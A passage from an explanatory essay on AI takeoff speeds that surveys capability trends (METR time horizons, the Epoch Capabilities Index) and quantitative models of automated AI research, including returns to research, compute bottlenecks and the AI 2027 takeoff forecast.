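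Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than tripled each year. Growth has since sped up. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons were growing tenfold a year by early 2026, or doubling every 3.6 months. METR published new results that November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reported that the doubling time was still about 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person a working week.

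The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans about thirteen months of progress at the recent pace. It is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November tasks are longer, though METR mostly estimated how long people would need to complete them.

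A few tasks can also distort an estimate. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet received a horizon of 59 minutes although it completed almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

Errors of this kind matter less to the slope. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the doubling time is still correct. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would affect the slope.

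Equal multiples of human time may also not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Models covered most of that easier range between GPT-4 and o1, which may explain some of the speed-up in 2024, but not the rise from about 40 minutes to five hours during 2025.

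### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more ground by combining the results of 37 benchmarks into one score. Indexes of this kind use a formula from educational testing, in which the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The model's ability is *θ*, the question's difficulty is *b*, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When *a* is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time. Fitting abilities and difficulties together lets researchers compare models that took different tests. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

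Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though its data from before 2023 are uncertain. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. The two findings aren't fully independent evidence of a faster trend, because both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can grade.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight possible curves by how well they predict later results. For the index, METR's horizons and a set of maths tests, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves fitted almost as well. A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working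 code without outside tools, unlike the conditions in which companies now train models. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of slope would be hard to detect.

### Whether a steeper line is a jump

A jump puts a system far above the old trend on the day it appears, whereas after a change of slope the gap grows gradually. If progress on the index rises from 8 to 15 points a year, the best model is about half a point above the old trend after a month, 7 points above it after a year and 21 after three years. Someone who tested only one model every three years could easily mistake the steeper slope for a jump.

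In 2021 Christiano had measured the size of a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equaled, about ten for Go. He had said he would be surprised by a single idea worth more than a fourfold increase in spending. Yudkowsky had asked how far the older method would have to be scaled up to match the new one, and had also considered effects on the world.

o1 was a small jump by the first of these standards. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, which was released with the first version of o1, a score of about 137. That is 7 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released three months earlier, and a 7-point gain would have taken about a year at the old rate. METR's original measurements show hardly any jump, with horizons of about 22 minutes for o1-preview and about 18 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

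The other standards are less favourable to Christiano. No single figure can be compared with his fourfold limit because, as Epoch AI notes, the gain from reasoning depends on how much thinking the model does. But on competition maths the gain was very large for what it cost. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's extra training at about $294,000, compared with nearly $6 million for the pretrained model it was built on. Nobody would expect 5% more pretraining to raise an AIME score from 15.6% to over 70%. Reasoning was also a central area of research at a leading company, so Christiano can't dismiss it as neglected, as he did Atari games. He can point out that the gain was much smaller on broad measures, and that DeepSeek matched o1's maths scores within months, which left OpenAI with no lasting lead.

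Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release publicly, looked like another jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated from Anthropic's version of the index that the model represented six months of progress in two. That put it four months ahead of schedule, far less than the ten years in Go.

The suggestion that progress had permanently sped up was more important, but it rested on very little data. Anthropic's figures gave a new slope 1.9 times the old one if the trend changed at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times if it changed at Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos. Outsiders who converted Mythos's score to Epoch's scale got about 161. The steeper estimate implied a rise of about 67 points a year, or 28 points in five months. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the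 best score by the autumn was 166. That is also close to what a steady rise of 14 points a year from o1-mini would have produced after two years.

Todd considered four possible explanations for the Mythos result: it was a fluke, Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of training compute, AI was learning general skills for long tasks, or AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He found the first two most plausible, partly because Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times larger. If so, much of the jump came from spending, which fits Christiano's account of progress.

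However, Mythos was much better at hacking, and Anthropic thought it too risky for general release. Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds explains this better than how many months Mythos was ahead of the trend, because a model only slightly ahead can be the first to do something dangerous reliably.

### Practice material and its price

A reasoning model can help to train its successors. DeepSeek had a partly trained model attempt many problems, kept about 600,000 good solutions and used them in a later stage of R1's training. It then used these and other examples to teach much smaller models to reason. If a model solves a problem only once in a hundred attempts, a developer can still get a correct solution by running enough attempts, and a successor trained on such solutions may solve the problem far more often. Developers can therefore use computing power to produce training data, which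 makes a shortage of human text less likely to slow a takeoff. The method is still limited to problems that the current model can sometimes solve, and it requires a way to recognise a correct solution.

The steeper trend may also become expensive to sustain. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. If pretraining costs $100 million and reinforcement learning costs $1 million, two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning raise the total from $101 million to $200 million, but a third raises it to $1.1 billion. The forum commenter Matheus Popst similarly argued that the acceleration could be temporary, because companies were scaling up costly methods from a very low starting point. He added that the acceleration began at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help.

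METR's November results show no slowdown yet, but Greenblatt concluded that companies' large increases in reinforcement learning had produced no very large jumps. He had seen reasonably strong arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, whereas GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

Some people expect horizons to grow faster as they get longer, even without more spending. As Todd describes their reasoning, an AI that has learned the planning and error correction for tasks lasting weeks should also be able to handle tasks lasting months. One of his readers had become more sceptical of this. A junior programmer who can finish a feature over several weeks can't necessarily direct a million-line project, so longer tasks may require new skills at each stage.

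### How far the training carries over

Reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can check the result, so a steep trend in programming may not extend to all other work. METR's November tests included a task in which models designed evaluations for METR's own research. Faisal reported that the staff found none of the evaluations good enough to use, although Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" and every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

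*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Some of that gap may come from impossible requests. If 15% of the tasks staff assign can't be done, an AI has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as the length of ordinary office tasks that AI can take over.

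In 2026 the LessWrong writer lc and Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, argued about the cause of this unevenness. lc thought that language models gained most of their generality in pretraining, and that the main gains since 2024 came from specialised practice that carried over poorly to other tasks. If practice carried over well, lc asked, why wouldn't developers train models mostly on maths, where problems are easy to produce, and let them get better at law and programming as a result?

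Habryka answered that a model trained only on maths would overfit to the peculiarities of its practice problems and stop improving even at maths. He thought companies needed varied practice tasks to improve any one skill. Specialised training could push a model a little ahead in one field, but the large gains between generations were broad, and models trained to be good software engineers also became good lawyers.

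Rohin Shah leaned towards lc's view. He had thought there was some chance that reinforcement learning would generalise as widely as early instruction-following training had. He saw so little generalisation of that kind in o1 and o3 that he moved slightly towards expecting advanced AI later. He thought a company that wanted a model that was better at maths should train it on more maths problems, and that Claude was weaker at maths because Anthropic had given it less priority. Habryka agreed about adding maths problems, so they differed mainly over how much of the progress between model generations was general.

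Lee's scores give Habryka some support. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on maths and 164 on software engineering, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software engineering. These differences are small compared with the rise of nearly 30 points since o1-mini. But every leading company trains on both maths and software, so both scores would rise even if training on one didn't help with the other. WeirdML scores rose at a steady pace while other scores sped up, which fits lc's view better. lc suggested testing this more directly by measuring how much of the gain from software training shows up in unrelated work. AI companies have probably measured this but haven't published the results.

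If lc and Shah are right, companies have to build abilities one field at a time, and outsiders can get some warning from what the companies choose to train. But if Habryka is right, practice in programming could also improve abilities that nobody meant to train, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares feared. Dario Amodei expects broader training to have a similar effect, and compared it to GPT-2, which began to generalise only after OpenAI had trained it on a wide range of internet text.

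## Why the argument moved to AI doing AI research

Humans did nearly all the research behind GPT-3, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. Two people can therefore agree that every advance so far was continuous and still disagree about what will happen once AI does the research. One may expect a temporary boost, after which progress slows because the easy ideas are gone. The other may expect each improvement to arrive sooner than the last, until AI makes years of progress in months.

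In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". This idea became the main question about takeoff between 2023 and 2025, when forecasters began to model it with numbers. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy was a forerunner of this work. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander wrote that tools like Codex would speed up AI research a little, and that near-human systems would eventually do the vast majority of it. Epoch AI then estimated how much software improves when people put more research into it. By the spring of 2025, Davidson was publishing papers on the subject at Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, and the AI 2027 scenario had come out with its own takeoff forecast.

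The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), by the team behind AI 2027, sorts most past work on takeoff after full automation into two groups. The first contains qualitative arguments and simple calculations, including essays by Yudkowsky and Christiano, and the second contains models of AI improving its own software.

### The loop with chips fixed

Daniel Eth and Davidson made the case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagined a company whose AI can do all of its researchers' work and which gets no more chips from then on. As in Davidson's earlier example, the company can run many copies of the AI on the chips that trained it. Eth and Davidson thought that the chips needed to train a leading model in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this would rise to many millions within a few years.

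The AI copies look for better software, including training methods, data and the tools that help a model carry out long tasks. When they find an improvement, the same chips can run more copies, or faster and more capable ones. These copies then do more research, which leads to further improvements.

AI could also design better chips or build more of them, but those loops have longer delays. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) write in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that training a new model takes about three months, mass-producing a better chip takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. They expect the software loop to start first and to have the most potential to be sudden. If it is too weak to keep accelerating, the chip loops could still speed up AI later.

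### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

A feedback loop doesn't guarantee acceleration, because improvements also get harder to find. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software and *I* the total research effort that has gone into it so far. The models assume that

*S* = *I*^*r*

The exponent *r* is called the returns to research. It is the number of times *S* doubles when *I* doubles once. To double *S*, *I* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But if the amount of research AI does in a day grows in proportion to *S*, twice as much effort is available for each new doubling. Dividing the work by the workforce gives

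time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if *r* is below 1, it takes more. Here is what happens when the first doubling takes a month:

| *r* | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
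|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 4.8 months | 25 months |

When *r* is 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that an endless series of them would take about nine months. Software can't improve forever on a fixed stock of chips, so *r* must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much AI would improve before then. It would also be hard to tell early on whether *r* was 1.2 or 0.8, because the two cases are less than a month apart after three doublings.

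This condition resembles Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, in which a small difference in *k* determines whether the reaction grows or dies out. But when *r* is slightly above 1, progress accelerates only slightly. Christiano's fastest plausible case in 2021 was extreme by this formula. He imagined each doubling taking half as long as the last, which would require an infinite *r*, meaning that research never gets harder.

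*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives world population as an example of a feedback loop that accelerated. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land and also came up with more ways to farm it better, so the food supply more than doubled when the population doubled.

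### The evidence for r

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast software improves with how fast human research effort grows. One study found that the typical computer algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by roughly 7% a year, so Forethought gets a rough *r* of 28 ÷ 7 = 4, though Eth and Davidson didn't put much weight on this figure.

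Eth and Davidson trusted Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition more, which was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures cover only efficiency, but better software also gives AI new abilities, so Eth and Davidson raised their best guess to between 1 and 4.

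However, researchers in all these fields had ever more computing power for experiments, so some of the progress attributed to them may have come from more chips. Eth and Davidson cut their range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips, although how much difference this makes is heavily disputed. Because 1 is well inside the reduced range, the evidence doesn't show whether the loop would accelerate. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that it would at about 50%, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

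### Training each new generation

The simple formula assumes that better software improves the automated researchers at once, but a company may have to train a new model first. If this always took three months, progress couldn't speed up indefinitely. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025), Davidson answers that some of the gains can go towards faster training. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time.

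His rough median estimate, ignoring training time, was that software would have to double five times before the pace of progress doubled. Training must also become twice as fast, which takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer but doesn't stop. In an extreme case where one doubling of software would have been enough to double the pace, training time raises that to two, so it matters most in the fastest scenarios.

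This calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter as AI gradually takes over the research. Davidson also tried a model in which training still takes 100 days when full automation arrives. The explosion then took about three times as long as it did without retraining, and lasted more than ten months unless he chose very extreme values. Training would therefore delay the explosion more after an unexpected leap to full automation than after a gradual approach.

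A lack of good data could also cause a delay. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that developers now get good data largely from human work, which won't help once AI is better than the experts. AI would then have to produce better data than any that exists. Reinforcement learning can already do this for some tasks, so the article concludes that the problem will probably slow an explosion but not stop it.

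### A one-off speed-up can be large by itself

Automation can make AI progress much faster without making it keep accelerating. If a company replaces its researchers with a much larger automated workforce, progress might become eight times as fast. It then stays at that speed if *r* is 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1, though the company may still make a great deal of progress while it slows.

Forethought gives an example in which software doubles in the first month after automation and *r* is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year, which Eth and Davidson thought might be similar to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems in 2025 from software and chips together. If *r* is 3 instead, progress accelerates after the same first month, and the next four doublings take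 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

People who argue about an intelligence explosion can therefore disagree about the initial speed-up or about what happens after it. Someone who expects a large speed-up but a low *r* should expect a year of rapid progress and then a slowdown. If the speed-up is small but *r* is high, progress would be unremarkable at first and much faster later.

### Forethought's simulation

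Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the size of the explosion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a little over four months after Davidson's paper with Eth. They defined full automation as AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That multiplies research labour by 900, but they expected a much smaller increase in the pace of progress, because the copies would duplicate some of one another's work and share chips for experiments.

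They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Value of parallel labour, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input, *p*, measures how many times the pace of research doubles if the number of researchers working in parallel doubles. It makes acceleration gentler than in the simple formula:

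time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

With both at their medians, each doubling takes about 0.97 times as long as the last, rather than 0.89 times. In the model, *r* also falls as software approaches its limits, so any acceleration eventually ends.

Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress happening in one year, and about a 20% chance of ten years' progress in that time. They gave a 40% chance of three years' progress within four months. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* illustrates the three-year case with a company that starts with 10 million digital workers. A year later, the same chips could run about 270 million, each more capable.

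The figure for three years doesn't depend much on acceleration. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and accounts for half of AI progress. Matching three years of overall progress through software alone would therefore take six years of software progress at that rate, or 24 doublings. After an eightfold speed-up, each doubling takes about 11 days, so all 24 take about nine months even if the pace rises no further. Ten years of progress requires 80 doublings, which would take two and a half years at the same pace. Fitting them into one year requires either further acceleration or an initial speed-up of about twenty times.

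These results fall between the usual positions. Bostrom thought AI could plausibly go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. Erdil and Barnett doubted that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency, while Davidson and Houlden expected several tenfold gains.

### How much of the model is guesswork

The median *r* of 1.2 started from Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. Davidson and Houlden doubled this to 2.8 because better software also makes AI more capable, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training. They lowered it to 3 because the company would have no extra chips for experiments, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for easy gains on ever larger computers. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2, assuming software would be closer to its limits by 2030. Without the doubling, the same steps would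 give about 0.6, and the typical explosion would slow down from the start.

Their estimates of the initial speed-up were also uncertain. A survey had asked five AI researchers how much faster progress would be with this much automated labour. Their direct answers implied that software progress would be about ten times as fast, but their separate estimates of each source of the speed-up implied 28 times as fast.

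One reader complained that the paper looked far more rigorous than its evidence justified. Its estimate of how far software could improve included a guess that better data might make learning 3 to 300 times more efficient, and the reader asked why the upper figure was not 3,000 or 3 million. Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code and that he had spent most of the paper estimating its inputs from several angles. But he agreed that the estimates of the limits were especially speculative. He also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's stated aim of working out exactly how dramatic an explosion would be.

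The reader's criticism affects some results more than others. When Davidson allowed up to 16 tenfold gains beyond the efficiency of human learning, instead of 10, the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points. An explicit model lets critics run this kind of test, but its percentages still mostly reflect the modellers' judgement.

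### The takeoff forecast in AI 2027

In *Takeoff Forecast*, the takeoff part of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used a series of milestones instead of counting software doublings. They assumed that AI would reach the first milestone in March 2027 and that training compute would not increase afterwards.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of software research | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
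|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best engineer, much faster and in many copies | 5 times | 4, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best AI researcher, also faster and in many copies | 25 times | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research vastly better than the best person's | 250 times | 95 | November 2027 |
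| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task vastly better than the best person | 2,000 times | | April 2028 |

The forecast starts with an estimate of how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divides it by the speed-up from AI. At 25 times the human pace, 19 years of research takes about nine months. At 250 times, it takes four weeks. The speed-up rises between those two levels along the way, and the median in a simulation was about four months. The work gets much harder at each stage, but in the median case the speed-up grows even faster.

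Kokotajlo and Lifland were open about the uncertainty in their forecast. Their 80% range for the last gap was 2.4 years to a million years of human research, and their range for the arrival of superintelligence was June 2027 to after 2100. One method of calculating the speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher gave 417 times, which they rejected because it felt too high. They chose 25 because two other methods, both based on small surveys, gave 24 and 26. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

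The same month, they and their colleagues published a new model in which skill at choosing and interpreting experiments is the main source of any explosion. In the 2025 scenario's model, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each would take 1.2 times as long if only this skill improved, although AI Futures Project found that doublings still got faster in 38% of its simulations. The forecasters' central estimate had moved from doublings that get faster to doublings that get slower, mainly because they changed how they modelled the question.

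### Why smooth progress could look abrupt

Eth and Davidson stressed that their argument doesn't depend on a discontinuous jump, since each improvement can be ordinary. But outsiders usually see only the models a company releases, and when *r* is above 1, the amount of progress between releases keeps growing.

Regular releases can make continuous progress look like a sudden jump. In the earlier case, *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a month. If the company releases its best model every three months, software efficiency doubles three times before the first release, an 8-fold gain. It doubles six more times before the second release, a further 64-fold gain. The formula gives another 25 doublings before the third, a factor of more than 30 million, though software would probably reach its limits before then and retraining would slow the process.

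A government that monitored chips might not notice a software explosion, because AI would improve while the amount of computing power stayed the same. Most of the proposals for regulating AI that Eth and Davidson reviewed use computing power as a sign of what a company can do. Forethought therefore recommends that companies measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders. It also recommends that they test whether each new model can automate AI research before they train or deploy it, because by the time acceleration is obvious it may be too late to put safeguards in place.

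## Whether a fixed stock of chips would stop the loop

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A new way to filter data or adjust a network's parameters can look sensible and still make the model worse, and nobody has a theory good enough to predict this. Some tests also have to be large, because a method that helps a small model may not help a big one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and about 10% for final training runs.

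If a company automates its research but gets no more chips, Erdil and Barnett expect its AI researchers to end up waiting for results, while Forethought expects them to find ways to learn far more from the same chips. They disagree about what economists call the elasticity of substitution, or σ, which here measures how easily extra research labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

### How far extra researchers can replace chips

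A standard economic formula combines two inputs with a constant σ. If *K* is the compute available for research, *L* is the amount of research labour and both have equal weight, the pace of software progress is

*Y* = [½*K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Set *K* and *L* to 1 today, so that *Y* is also 1. Now keep *K* at 1 and let *L* grow without limit. If σ is below 1, the exponent on *L* is negative, so the labour term shrinks to zero and leaves

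maximum pace = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, this is 2¹, so an infinite number of researchers could only double the pace. When σ is 5/6, or about 0.83, it is 2⁵, or 32 times. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(*KL*), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, and there is no maximum. The table gives the pace of progress as a multiple of today's:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
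|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery in American manufacturing, which would limit software progress to about five times its recent pace. That would rule out even the milder explosion in Forethought's simulation, which needs six times the recent pace. Progress wouldn't stay at the maximum either, because ideas get harder to find.

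According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), economists' estimates of σ for other industries imply that AI progress could reach at most 2 to 100 times today's pace. Forethought argues that σ is higher in AI research, most likely between 0.83 and 1, and thinks the exact value within that range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But after a thousandfold increase in labour, progress at σ = 0.83 is already only a third as fast as at σ = 1.

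Even without a cap, a shortage of compute can stop progress from accelerating. AI companies spend more of their research money on compute than on people, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, put compute's share at about two thirds. In the Cobb-Douglas case, this means that research effort grows only with the cube root of labour, so eight times as many researchers double it. The effective returns to research, *r*, are then a third of their value with labour as the only input. This lowers Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below the 1 needed for acceleration.

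Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, started from the same uncorrected estimates. They calculated that if no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Whether AI progress speeds up tenfold or gradually slows down can therefore depend on this one correction. Davidson and Houlden had made a much smaller correction, cutting *r* from 4 to 3 to account for the lack of extra chips for experiments. If they had divided the 4 by three and kept their other adjustments, their median would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

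### Evidence from company budgets

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what AI companies had chosen to buy. They collected 27 yearly observations of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, the earliest from 2014 and the latest from 2024. For each year they estimated the company's headcount, wages, research compute and the price of renting its chips. If companies buy the cheapest mix of people and compute that gets the research done, then

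ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. A company would use about 40% more compute per employee if σ were 0.5, and six times as much if σ were 2.58. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute and that a fixed stock of chips wouldn't cap progress.

However, research may depend less on the amount of compute than on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. Whitfill and Wu estimated that number by dividing research compute by the compute used for training. When they repeated the analysis with it in place of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more large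 experiments.

The answer reversed because companies had been spending a growing share of their research money on compute. Per unit, compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and a company that spends a larger share on an input as it gets cheaper is substituting it for labor. But training runs had grown so quickly that each full-scale experiment had become more expensive. Measured by that price, the growing share means that companies found compute hard to replace.

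When σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu's model allows an explosion only if better software makes further improvements so much easier to find that progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed team of humans. They thought this was fairly implausible.

Their data are too weak to choose between the two versions. They took from a press report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its compute for experiments implies a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three, so their figure was at least very uncertain. If the true ratio was different but constant, σ would be unaffected. But their method assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledged that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also had to guess many wages from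 job advertisements and websites such as Glassdoor.

Whitfill and Wu tried several variations and described the results as similar. One variation, which priced compute differently, lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line. An estimate of 0.89 would still allow progress about 300 times as fast as today's if both inputs had equal weight. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with Cunningham and other economists in 2026, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive.

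### Gains that appear only at large scale

A fixed stock of chips also limits the size of the models a company can train. If new methods work best on larger models, the company might be unable to benefit from many of the improvements its AI researchers could find.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* had estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of this gain. They took small transformers, replaced modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, improved it by a factor of 7.9 at small scale. Multiplying their separate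 effects would have given 21.7.

The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with scale. Transformers were about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute that developers used in 2023 and estimated an advantage of 352 times. They could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times, or about 11.7 doublings. More than 10 of those doublings came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale, the move to transformers and the Chinchilla correction.

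This makes past software progress a poor guide to progress on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose researchers train ever larger transformers of the same modern design. These models appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but show no annual improvement when compared with ordinary transformers of the same size. The apparent progress comes from growth in compute and would stop if that growth stopped. Chan and colleagues point out that this is a further reason to suspect that existing estimates of *r* are too high.

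Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with this formula:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 10, improving *A* from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100. Any further improvement in *A* is useless until the company gets more chips.

A shortage of chips could also prevent researchers from discovering good methods. A method that would greatly improve a large model might barely improve a small one, or even make it worse, so researchers who can run only small tests would discard it.

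The evidence comes from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations from them. Gundlach and colleagues warn that their totals depend heavily on how quickly LSTMs improve with scale, and that better tuning might have improved the LSTMs' results. They also ran no experiments on training data, another major source of progress. Even so, the gap between transformers and LSTMs widened within the range they tested, so the evidence that scale matters doesn't come only from extrapolation.

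A company that stops buying chips keeps the benefit of every method that works at its current scale. If it expanded shortly before automating its research, there may also be many methods suited to the new scale that nobody has looked for yet. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the finding that some algorithmic gains depend on scale could support an argument either for or against a software explosion, depending on the rest of the model. It treats the finding as only weak evidence that forecasts based on past software progress are invalid.

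### Smaller, cheaper and better-chosen experiments

Forethought's main answer to the compute objection is that automated researchers would do research differently. They could run smaller experiments and extrapolate the results, choose tests more carefully, stop bad runs early and make every part of the code more efficient. Forethought argues that a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, so estimates from manufacturing probably exaggerate the bottleneck in AI.

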